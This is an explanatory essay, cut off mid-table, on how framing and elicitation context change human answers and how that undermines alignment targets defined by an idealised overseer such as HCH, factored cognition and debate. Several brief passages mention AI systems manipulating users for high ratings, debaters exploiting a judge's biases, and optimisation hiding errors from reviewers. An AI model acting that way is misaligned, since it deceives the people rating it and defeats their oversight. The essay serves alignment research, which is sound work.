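# How framing and context change human judgment, and what that means for AI targets defined by an idealised human overseer

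## What an idealised overseer is and where human answers enter

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Some proposals define this as doing whatever a hypothetical person would answer or approve if they had more information, more time to think or better help than real people have. This person is called an *idealised overseer*, and the changes that turn a real person into one are the *idealisation*. Every version of the idea relies at some point on human answers to questions, and people answer the same question differently depending on how it is asked.

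*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives "Should we interview Eve?" as an example of a question an AI system might have to answer, with Eve's résumé and links to her past work attached. Suppose a colleague puts this question to Martin, who runs the team Eve would join, and gives him two minutes on a busy morning to answer. Her work samples are very good, but her résumé has an unexplained two-year gap. Martin looks for a clear reason to say yes, is put off by the gap, and says no. If the colleague had asked whether to reject her, he would have looked for a clear reason to do that, found the gap too weak a reason, and kept her under consideration. If he had been asked to mark her out of ten straight after reading an outstanding application, he would have given her five, one below the firm's cut-off. If he had had a free afternoon and no deadline, he would have told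 the colleague to phone her first and ask about the gap.

Martin is fictional, but experiments have recorded similar shifts in real people. Eve is the same in every case, and only the *elicitation context* changes: the wording, the order, the response method, the instructions, the time allowed and the state Martin is in. If a designer builds a hiring assistant to do whatever Martin would approve, the designer has named the overseer but hasn't said which of his answers counts.

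### Why researchers define targets through a person

Nobody knows how to write human values down as rules. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) uses "values" to mean a person's full set of detailed preferences, not just a general goal such as happiness. These are hard to write down partly because they are entangled with facts. For example, a rule that mentions gender needs a model that recognises gender, and the paper cites commercial classifiers that had a 1% error rate on white men but failed on black women up to 34% of the time. People also have sound intuitions without being able to state the rule behind them.

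The obvious substitute is to ask people about particular cases and train a system on their answers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the usual methods for this, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. For Martin, that would mean a stable number could represent how much he wants to interview Eve.

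Unaided answers are also often mistaken. Irving and Askell write that quick replies reflect bias more than deliberation, and that some questions need knowledge the person lacks. For example, deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice takes knowledge of both medicine and law. Other questions, such as which transit system would be best, are too complex for anyone to work out in their head. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the same problem in training. For tasks such as setting economic policy, a single person can neither do the work nor judge how well someone else did it, except perhaps after watching the results for years. If designers use a convenient proxy instead, such as users' reported satisfaction, they may get a system that maintains false appearances or manipulates users into giving high ratings.

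Idealisation responds to both difficulties by taking the answer a person would give after having their biases pointed out and being given all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time. Irving and Askell call this "reflective equilibrium", a term from philosophy. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility U(w) of a possible world w as how good the author would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection, because the author has no direct specification of U. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, had already tried to make such a goal precise. He did not think it an adequate solution to controlling AI, but it was the first precisely specified goal he knew of that would not obviously end terribly.

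### Four versions of the idea

*HCH* stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in 2016), Paul Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. In an example from a reader of the post, Hugh sees that three lemmas would settle a mathematical conjecture and sends each one to the machine, where a copy of Hugh either proves the lemma or splits it again. Christiano calls HCH an inaccessible ideal and defines variants that engineers could build, such as an algorithm that predicts what a human would say after consulting that same algorithm. He writes that HCH is, for now, the best way to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment".

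*Factored cognition* means answering a hard question by splitting it into small ones, each handled by someone who sees only that part. *Factored Cognition*, by the research non-profit Ought, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and during that time you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes. If each copy can delegate to 100 more, up to 10,101 people work on the one question. Iterated amplification, the training method of Christiano and colleagues, has the same structure. A human splits a question, copies of the current AI system answer the parts, the human combines their answers, and the system learns to reproduce the result. The method's only standard for a good answer is the one implicit in how the human combines the parts, a step that usually involves value judgments as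 well as facts.

In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Both systems see the question and state their answers, then take turns making a limited number of short statements. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner by following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each system trains by playing it against a copy of itself. If one proposes Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali, the first may object that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second may reply that an expedited passport takes two weeks. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

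These proposals resemble an older group of philosophical accounts of what is good for a person, called *ideal-advisor theories*. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati, says roughly that what is good for someone is what she would want for herself if she fully grasped, in intellect and in imagination, her situation and the ways her life might go. The theory makes her good depend on what this informed self would want her actual self to pursue, because the two selves need different things. For example, someone who wants to catch a train does well to look up the timetable, while her fully informed self already knows the times and has no wish to look.

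In HCH and factored cognition, a human answers at every node of the tree. The judge in a debate gives only one verdict, at the end, but training teaches both debaters to win that verdict. An ideal-advisor theory depends on what the ideal self would advise. In each case, a real, simulated or imagined person receives a question in some form and returns an answer.

### Notation for a person who answers questions

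Theorists of debate already have a formal stand-in for this person. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, want to train a system to draft long contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions, without paying an expert to read each contract in full. They model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that takes a string of bits and returns 0 or 1, and they look for procedures that consult it only a few times. In a second version of the model each reply is an independent random variable. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes such a *human oracle* as

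H: X → ΔY

where X is the set of questions, Y the set of possible answers, and ΔY the set of probability distributions over Y. Martin's distribution for the question about Eve might be 30% yes and 70% no.

That function returns one distribution for each question, but Martin's distribution of answers to the same question varies with context. We can therefore write H(q, c) for the distribution of his answers to a question with content q in elicitation context c. We could instead treat each wording as a separate question, since an oracle reads a string and "Should we turn Eve down?" is a different string. The model would then include neither the fact that both wordings concern the same decision nor a rule for which answer governs when they conflict. The string would also omit Martin's tiredness and the file he read just before, unless the designer added them.

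The line between content and context is partly a matter of judgment. Irving and Askell cite an experiment in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 résumés to real employers and randomised whether the name sounded white or African American. The name significantly changed the chance of a response. A name is part of the résumé, so it looks like content, but most people would agree that it should make no difference to the employer's answer, which is how we normally think of context.

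A target built from H is undefined until its designer either fixes c or gives a rule for combining contexts. One such rule is a weighted average,

H̄(q) = Σ w(c) H(q, c)

with weights w(c) that sum to one. Suppose Martin favours an interview with probability 0.3 when the colleague asks whether to interview Eve, and 0.8 when the colleague asks whether to turn her down. Equal weights give 0.55, and a system that follows the likelier answer interviews her. Put twice as much weight on the first wording and the figure falls to about 0.47, and she is out.

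### Why the answers differ

Some of the spread is *random variation*. If the colleague asks Martin the same thing in the same context on several mornings, his replies are repeated draws from one distribution, and the variation averages out if the draws are independent. With a 0.6 chance of yes on each draw, the majority of 101 draws is yes about 98% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this when the oracle is random, repeating the protocol and taking the majority outcome.

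The same arithmetic works against the designer when a context pushes the chance of yes to 0.4, because the majority answer is then no about 98% of the time. Irving and Askell warn of this using Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about voting which shows that majorities strengthen weakly good judgments and make weakly bad ones worse. A *systematic shift* is a change that a context causes in the same direction every time, and more answers from that context only measure it more exactly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' own biases can have this effect when people oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. The UK AISI post concludes that a procedure can overcome noise in H by sampling enough, but has to ask different questions where H is systematically wrong. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, suggest taking the majority answer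 after rephrasing the question or asking several people. Rephrasing does reach other contexts, but someone has to decide which rephrasings to include. A shift shows only that two contexts produce different answers, and deciding which is wrong requires a further standard.

When an interested party chooses the context, one that would rarely arise by accident can become the usual one. Eve's recruiter would prefer that the colleague ask Martin whether to turn her down. In a debate, the debaters choose most of what the judge reads, and Irving and Askell point out that the best strategy against a weak judge may be to exploit the judge's biases. Such selection can also happen without anyone intending it. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), optimisation pressure on AI research agents concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

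Finally, Martin may have had *no settled opinion* about Eve before anyone asked. In that case no context distorts his view, because he forms it while answering. Irving and Askell quote the economist Robert Sugden, who rejects the picture of a human being as a "neoclassically rational entity" inside an "error-prone psychological shell". Irving and Askell themselves believe the right answer is a meaningful concept even when the person cannot supply it, though they think it unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual humans. That uncertainty matters because correcting Martin's answers makes sense only if he has an opinion to correct them towards, and his answers may not show whether he does. H(q, c) can vary across contexts in the same way whether his opinion is distorted or missing.

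### Two questions about arbitrariness

Calling the choice of a context arbitrary conflates the question of whether there is any reason to prefer that context with the question of whether the alternatives would lead to materially different outcomes.

A reason for choosing one wording or context over another has to be independent of the answer it produces. If the point of asking Martin is to find out whether yes is right, the fact that a wording gets him to say yes is no reason to use it. There is a reason to show him Eve's work samples before asking, so that choice is not arbitrary, even though it may well decide whether she gets an interview. By contrast, nothing favours asking on a Tuesday over a Wednesday, and if Martin's answers have the same distribution on both days, the colleague can toss a coin.

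The choice of context is troubling only when no reason favours it and it affects the outcome. The designer can defend a choice that is supported by a reason, however much it affects the outcome, and doesn't need to defend one that makes no difference. The choice between Martin's two wordings is plausibly troubling, because both present him with the same decision, neither is obviously more neutral, and Eve gets her interview under only one of them.

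"Outcomes" here means what happens to Eve, which doesn't always depend on what Martin says. If the firm phones every borderline applicant, all four of his answers might lead to the same phone call. Irving and Askell hope for something similar when they propose that, when people disagree, a system should pick an action that is reasonable either way or wait for more human deliberation. But framing can also affect many outcomes at once. Martin's busy morning loses one applicant an interview, while a wording that a designer builds into an AI system's target can bias thousands of decisions in the same direction.

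## How far people's answers move

Martin's answers are invented, but survey researchers and psychologists have measured shifts like his since at least 1941. Some are large and appear in almost every sample, while others depend on a few disputed datasets. The evidence is strongest for effects of the response method and the wording, and weakest for effects of the person's own condition.

### Choosing a bet and pricing a bet

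People can reverse a preference between two unchanged options simply because someone asks them for a price instead of a choice. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed this with pairs of bets such as these:

- a safer bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a riskier bet, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

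The safer bet has an expected value of 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the riskier one 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. These are almost equal, so a person can reasonably prefer either bet. But under standard theories of choice, a person's choices and prices reflect the same underlying value, so they should put the higher price on whichever bet they prefer.

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates saw pairs of bets, one safer and one riskier, and chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Of these students, 127 (73%) set a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Across the six pairs analysed, students chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher in 42.5% of responses.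 They chose the riskier bet but priced the safer one higher in only 3.1%. Students rated their preferences just as strong when they later reversed them as when they didn't, so the reversals weren't due to indifference.

Careless answers would produce some reversals, so Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain all of them. Suppose that a fraction p of true preferences favour the safer bet, and that people misreport at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let a be the share of responses that favour the safer bet both times and d the share that favour the riskier bet both times. Let b be the share that choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher, and c the share that do the opposite. The error rates then cancel out:

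p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

In the first experiment a = 0.085, b = 0.425, c = 0.031 and d = 0.459, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. No value of p gives that, because p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25. The other two experiments also gave values above 0.25, so the reversals are a systematic shift.

Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that a person pricing a bet starts from the amount they could win and adjusts downwards, usually by too little. A 99% chance of $4 needs hardly any adjustment, while a 33% chance of $16 needs a lot. Someone choosing between bets has no such starting point. In the first experiment, selling prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for the riskier bets and 7 cents below it for the safer ones. The second experiment asked 66 students for the most they would pay to play each bet in 49 pairs. The ratio between the two prizes correlated 0.55 with how many students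 priced the riskier bet higher, and −0.03 with how many chose the safer one. Asking for a buying price instead of a selling price also reduced the predicted reversals to 27% of responses, against 13% for the opposite kind, so the two ways of asking for a price gave different results.

In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel. They made each choice and named each price three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last. Even with these chances to answer carefully, the predicted reversals made up 32% of responses, and the opposite kind 5%. An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows one student's answers to a pair of bets worth 385 and 386 points on average. All three times, he chose the safer bet and priced it at 400 points, but he priced the riskier one at 500, 650 and then 550. Although his prices for the riskier bet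 vary at random by up to 150 points, all three are higher than his price for the bet he chose.

The researchers then interviewed 11 of the 14 and pressed them to resolve the conflict. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. The interviewer told the other five about a "money pump", a series of trades that each look acceptable but together lose money. For example, the student in the transcript could buy the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one, which he prefers, and sell that for 400, ending up where he started but with 150 fewer points. Three of the five then gave way, and two still refused. One student explained that he arrived at a price and a preference by "two different models" and wouldn't change either. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including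 for bets with negative expected value.

Grether and Plott, in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), ran experiments on preference reversals that were "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They considered whether participants had too little money at stake, were indifferent between the options, quoted high selling prices out of a habit of bargaining, or behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. The reversals persisted. They seemed to become more frequent with real incentives, although economists have since questioned the measure behind that comparison. Collins and James (2015) describe the reversals as robust to Grether and Plott's variations, but add that Cox and Grether (1996) reduced them. Cox and Grether had participants state prices repeatedly in an auction, with feedback, and reversals became less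 common over the rounds.

### Saving 200 people or losing 400

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

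Their explanation, *prospect theory*, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life counts for a little less than the one before. If v is the value people attach to an outcome, then v(200 saved) is more than a third of v(600 saved), which favours certainty. Losing 400 similarly feels worse than two-thirds of losing 600, which favours the gamble. The wording determines which reference point people use. (The full theory also gives probabilities adjusted weights.)

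The disease problem doesn't show which group answered wrongly. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems does. They gave 150 people two decisions to consider together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss. Combined, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. That pair is better because it has the same odds, but a $10 larger win or a $10 smaller loss. When the researchers showed 86 other people the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better pair. The separate decisions were therefore worse by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's answer, which is awkward for any procedure that gives the parts of a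 decision to different people.

The disease problem has replicated well, although with a smaller effect. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) tested it as one of 13 effects, using 36 samples (25 from the United States and 11 from other countries) with 6,344 people in total. Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them, was 1.13 in the original study and 0.60 in the replication. On a question that otherwise splits people evenly, 0.60 corresponds to a gap of about 29 percentage points between the wordings, down from the 50 that Tversky and Kahneman found. The table compares this effect with some of the other changes of context that Klein and colleagues tested.

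| What differed between the groups | Original d | Replication d | Samples with a significant effect in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high or low number before estimating daily births | 0.93 | 2.42 | 100% |
| "Allow" or "forbid" speeches against democracy | 0.65 | 1.96 | 97% |
| Lives saved or lives lost | 1.13 | 0.60 | 86% |
| Low or high answer options for hours of television | 0.50 | 0.49 | 67% |
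| Order of two questions about foreign reporters | 0.16 | 0.30 | 36% |
| An American flag in the background of photographs | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0% |
| Faint banknotes behind the questionnaire | 0.80 | −0.02 | 3% |

The "allow" and "forbid" wordings come from a 1941 study in which 62% of Americans said the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. The two wordings differ in much the same way as asking Martin whether to interview Eve and asking him whether to turn her down. The flag and the banknotes, which have nothing to do with the question, had no detectable effect. Results varied much less between samples than between effects, and it made little difference whether people answered online or in a laboratory, in the United States or abroad. A designer therefore can't expect to avoid the wording effects by picking a different overseer.

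FORRT's online atlas of replications lists four successful replications of the 1981 paper in its entry *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, including one from 2021 that used a real disease as well as an invented one. But repeating one scenario many times mostly confirms that people respond to that scenario. In *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, Monin and Oppenheimer criticise relying on single scenarios and recommend using several versions of the content, partly because that gives more realistic effect sizes.

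*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared moral judgments of the same case described in positive and in negative terms. In studies that gave each wording to a different group, the average effect was d = 0.50, which fell to 0.22 after a correction for journals' tendency to publish studies that find an effect. The corrected effect is about 11 percentage points on an evenly split question, which could easily decide a close judgment but would rarely overturn a lopsided one.

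These averages don't show how many individuals would change their answer, which matters if the overseer is one particular person. If 72% of one group choose the certain option when outcomes are described as lives saved, and 22% of another choose it when they are described as lives lost, at least 50% of people would answer the two versions differently. The figure could be as high as 94%, if everyone who chooses certainty in the second version would have gambled in the first. Comparing separate groups can't show where in that range the true figure lies. McDonald and colleagues criticise an earlier meta-analysis for inferring individual reliability from the gap between groups. They found only 19 articles that showed both wordings to the same people, against 86 that used separate groups.

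Some psychologists doubt that the two wordings are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader may take it to mean at least 200. A speaker's choice of words can also carry information. If a colleague asks Martin whether to turn Eve down, he may infer that the colleague has seen a problem with her. Some of what looks like a framing effect may therefore be a sensible response to evidence, but the designer would still have to decide what the question should imply.

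### Asking the same person again

People can give different answers to the same question even when its wording stays the same. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical political issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

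On a question about whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, people's answers four years apart matched about as well as their answers two years apart. If people had gradually been changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have matched less well. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions while most of the others answered more or less at random. He later called such answers *non-attitudes*. The people who give them have no existing opinion that a better question could uncover, and they produce one because an interviewer has asked for it.

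John Zaller and Stanley Feldman gave a less bleak account in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), which Zaller developed in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* the same year. They thought most people hold several conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind at that moment. Martin may sincerely admire Eve's work and also worry about the gap in her résumé. He says yes if he has just read her work samples and no if he has just read her résumé. On this account, his answers vary because he has too many relevant thoughts, and the context in which he is asked affects which ones he remembers.

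Moral judgments might be firmer than opinions about electric power. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) notes that people often treat stability as characteristic of moral judgment, although few researchers had tested this. He compared judgments about sacrificial dilemmas, where harming one person would save others, with answers to two standard questionnaires on moral values. In *How Stable Are Moral Judgments?* (2023), Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants to rate the same acts in such dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. Some of the ratings changed, and they examined possible explanations.

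Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney (*On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024). They repeated the same cases in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. On controversial cases, people departed from their usual answer around 10 to 18% of the time on average, with large differences between individuals. They did so more often when they found a case difficult or took longer to decide.

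If the answers are independent, variation of this size soon averages out. But all ten sessions used the same description of the patients and the same response method, so the study can't show whether another wording would change the usual answer.

### Tiredness and haste

The best-known evidence that a person's condition affects their judgment comes from Israeli parole boards. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, in *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), analysed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, but the share fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after a meal break. Taken at face value, that swing is larger than the one in Tversky and Kahneman's original disease problem.

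Danziger and colleagues' result probably shouldn't be taken at face value. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that the order of cases wasn't random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. They won about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation. Andreas Glöckner (2016) then showed by simulation that part of the drop could come from sensible planning. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will leave mostly unfavourable ones for the end of the session. He concluded that the original analysis had overestimated the effect, although his simulations don't show that it was zero.

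Later field studies have reached different conclusions. Julia Allan and colleagues (2019) found that nurses on Scotland's telephone health line made more cautious decisions the longer they had worked since a break. *No Evidence for Decision Fatigue Using Large-Scale Field Data from Healthcare* (David Andersson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a large preregistered test. A replication study also cast doubt on the laboratory theory behind decision fatigue, which holds that self-control uses up a limited resource. When 23 laboratories repeated one of the theory's standard experiments with more than 2,000 people, Martin Hagger and colleagues (2016) reported an effect close to zero (d = 0.04).

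Time pressure is easier to study because experimenters can assign deadlines at random. Lisa Guo, Jennifer Trueblood and Adele Diederich (2017) found that framing effects were larger when people had to choose quickly between gambles. But Gustav Tinghög and colleagues (2016) tested over 1,400 people in three countries and found that neither time pressure nor a distracting mental task changed their answers to moral dilemmas.

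The evidence on fatigue is weaker than the evidence for framing. In framing experiments, researchers assign the wording at random, and they have found effects in the same direction in dozens of samples. Most studies of fatigue rely on records of working days, when difficult or hopeless cases may arrive at particular hours for reasons unrelated to fatigue. It is still unwise to consult an exhausted overseer, but a designer who specifies rest breaks and leaves the wording of questions open has dealt with the less certain problem first.

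### Constructed or badly measured

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Paul Slovic concluded from preference reversals and framing effects that people often have no ready-made preference when someone asks for one. They construct it on the spot, and the method of asking affects what they construct. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler (1990) had illustrated the idea with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls balls and strikes as he sees them, and the second calls them as they are. The third insists that they are nothing until he calls them, and Slovic takes the same view of many preferences.

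The rival view is that people have stable preferences, which researchers measure badly. Christopher Achen (1975) reanalysed Converse's interviews on the assumption that each answer is a fixed opinion plus measurement error. The underlying opinions then looked very stable, and he attributed the changes in people's answers more to vague questions than to voters having vague opinions. The economist Charles Plott (1996) proposed that people discover their preferences through practice and feedback, which would make their first answers to unfamiliar questions a poor guide to what they want.

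Most of the findings above fit both views. Reversals between choosing and pricing could mean that people construct two preferences, or that they have one preference, which the large prize distorts when they name a price. The disease problem could mean that people have no settled attitude to risking lives, or that they have one and each wording pushes their answer away from it. The changing answers Converse found could come from voters without opinions or from questions that measure real opinions poorly. Boerstler and colleagues found that answers are less stable in hard cases, but this could mean that people build a new preference each time or that they struggle to discern a faint existing one.

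Everyone picked the better pair of gambles as soon as they saw the totals, which suggests that they had wanted more money all along and had not worked out the totals themselves. The two students who kept both answers after hearing the money pump explained are harder to describe as having one preference that the experiment measured badly. The decline in reversals in Cox and Grether's auctions seems to support Plott, but people may also have learned a consistent way of answering from the auction.

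Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) showed how easily that kind of consistency can arise. They played people an unpleasant noise, then asked some whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the payment they would need for noises of different lengths. People who had been asked about the larger sum wanted more throughout, but within each group people wanted more for longer noises. Someone who saw only one group's answers would have found orderly preferences, with no sign that their overall level depended on the sum people were first asked about.

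## Instructions, wording and time limits in HCH and factored cognition

In HCH, Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine that imitates Hugh using the machine. Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's post, pointed out that HCH is a family of procedures with two parameters, the human h and the time t that each copy has to think. Changing either parameter gives a different procedure, and possibly a different answer to the same question.

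Two parameters aren't enough. A person's answer to a question q depends on the elicitation context c, and in HCH it also depends on the machine, which we can call A. HCH is then any A that satisfies

A(q) = H(q, c, A)

for every question q, where H(q, c, A) is the answer the person gives in context c when he can consult A. (This treats each answer as fixed, although a real person's answers vary.) The time limit belongs to c. So do the instructions each copy receives, the wording of the sub-questions, the number of calls a copy can make, what it may see, and the person's state at the start.

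### What each setting changes

Suppose Martin is the human in the tree and the question is whether to interview Eve. If the designer replaces him with a colleague who once took two years off to care for a parent, every copy that reads Eve's résumé will probably judge the gap in it more kindly. Some copies may not ask about the gap at all, so replacing the person can change the sub-questions as well as the answers. According to *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), whether HCH is aligned probably depends heavily on which humans it contains and what policy they follow.

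The time budget affects the shape of the tree as well as how carefully each copy answers. With two minutes each, Martin's copies have to delegate most of the work, whereas with a free afternoon the copy at the top might read the whole application and delegate nothing. A limit on calls forces Martin to choose what to ask about before any evidence arrives. If he can think of ten things that bear on Eve's case but can ask about only three, he has to make a value judgment about which three matter most.

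Unlike in a survey, where a researcher chooses the wording, each copy in HCH words the questions for the copies below it, so a framing effect can enter anywhere in the tree. One Martin might ask "Is the gap a problem?" and another "Is there likely to be an innocent explanation for the gap?" The copy who replies sees only the wording he is given, and the copy who reads the reply may not realise that different wording would have changed it.

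Limiting what a copy sees can protect it from manipulative text, but it also hides how decisions combine. If a tree gave Tversky and Kahneman's two money decisions to different copies, it would probably end up with the worse pair of choices unless someone was assigned to work out the combined outcomes.

Finally, every copy starts in the same state. If the machine imitates Martin as he was on a busy morning, the tree contains a million copies of him in that state. Asking many of them the question and taking a vote would not remove a bias that they share.

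### When several sets of answers fit the definition

Even with all these settings fixed, the equation may not determine an answer. Suppose Martin responds to the question about Eve by putting the same question to the machine and repeating its answer. Whether the machine gives yes or no, Martin will say the same, so either answer is a perfect imitation of him. Longer loops have the same effect. For example, Martin might respond to a question about whether a career gap should count against an applicant by asking the machine what good managers do, and respond to that question by asking whether a career gap should count.

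If Martin always says the opposite of the machine's answer, the reverse problem arises, because neither yes nor no satisfies the equation. If the machine can return yes with probability p, the condition becomes p = 1 − p, and the only solution is p = 1/2.

A commenter called cousin_it raised a more worrying case with Christiano, in which the machine returns a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving that same answer. Every copy would then give it, so it would satisfy the definition as well as any sensible answer does. Christiano conceded that if chains of questions can loop or go on forever, HCH has a class of solutions rather than a unique one, even once H is specified. He said someone has to do the work of ruling out a bad solution, and he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer."

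Some independence helps in the simple loop. Suppose Martin repeats the machine's reply nine times in ten and otherwise thinks for himself, saying yes with probability 0.3. Then the probability p of a yes satisfies p = 0.9p + 0.1 × 0.3. The only solution is p = 0.3, the same as if he had answered alone. This independence does not protect against a brainwashing answer, because anyone who reads one stops thinking for himself.

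Another reader of the post, Richard Kennaway, suggested that Hugh should ask only questions that are smaller, in some well-ordered sense, than the one he received. Every chain of questions then ends with one he answers unaided, and the other answers are built up from there. It is easy to say which questions are smaller in multiplication, but much harder to say whether "What do good managers do?" is smaller than "Should a gap count?"

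One can also build HCH in stages. At stage 0 a person answers without a machine, and at each later stage n a person consults stage n − 1. Each stage has exactly one set of answers, but the answers may depend on where the designer starts and stops. A Martin who always repeats the machine gives his unaided stage 0 answer at every later stage, while the contrary Martin alternates between yes and no from one stage to the next.

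### Bob's good sense or Alice's manual

William Saunders, who also worked on Ought's experiments, described three ways to picture the human in HCH, each with its own explanation of why the system might be safe.

In the *Mechanical Turk* version, named after Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, a hired worker called Bob sees one question, thinks briefly, and either answers it or asks sub-questions. The case for safety is that Bob means well, reasons in a human way and writes messages that other people can read and check.

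In the *Lookup Table* version, a safety team led by Alice writes 100 million questions that it believes cover all human reasoning. For each question, it also writes the sub-questions to ask and simple code for combining the replies. This table replaces the human, and its safety depends entirely on whether the team filled it in well.

The *Overseer's Manual* version uses Bob again, and Alice's team writes a manual on how to break questions down, trains him to follow it, and monitors his work. Saunders compares this with translation. Nobody could write out a German version of every possible ten-word English sentence, but a trained person can translate any one of them. Bob similarly replaces a table too large to write. The case for safety depends on the team's preparation, including its predictions of how people like Bob will apply the manual.

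Saunders thinks the Mechanical Turk version gives an incomplete reason to expect safety. As the system grows, well-meaning Bobs could hand control to some unsafe process, deliberately or by accident. Only the other two versions include a stage where someone looks for such problems in advance.

A commenter objected that this gives up much of HCH's appeal. Some people had favoured the approach because the system would learn to reason in ways humans endorse, so researchers wouldn't have to find and solve every critical problem of reasoning before building it. If Bob only follows a manual, they would have to do that work after all. Saunders agreed "to some extent", but replied that Bob can still do things a table can't, such as noticing a typo in a question and answering correctly anyway, although a Bob who sees very little text can catch only a few such mistakes. The team could also add safeguards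 to the table, such as misspelt versions of each question and a thousand sanity checks. Saunders also accepted that this description of HCH doesn't fully explain what makes a good target for an AI system.

The manual also changes whose judgment the system reflects. Christiano offered HCH as a way to specify a human's enlightened judgment. When Bob follows a manual closely, much of that judgment belongs to Alice's team, who wrote it under their own deadlines and with their own wordings and habits of mind. Somebody also has to choose the context in which the team decides how Bob should answer.

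### One question under two manuals

Some questions have the same answer however a person splits them. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses 351 × 5,019 as an example, with 300 × 5,019 as a possible sub-question. Martin could split the multiplication by hundreds and tens or in some unusual way, and if every copy does its part correctly, the result is 1,761,669.

Questions about values don't generally work like this. Suppose the firm wants to know whether to phone Eve's former employer about the gap without telling her. The copy at the top sends two sub-questions to copies below, who answer without delegating further. One manual has the top copy weigh benefits against harms. The other has it ask who could fairly complain about an action, and recommend against the action if anyone could.

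| | Weighing manual | Complaints manual |
|---|---|---|
| Question to one copy | How useful would the call be, from 0 to 10? | Would the firm have a fair complaint if nobody called? |
| Answer | 7 | No |
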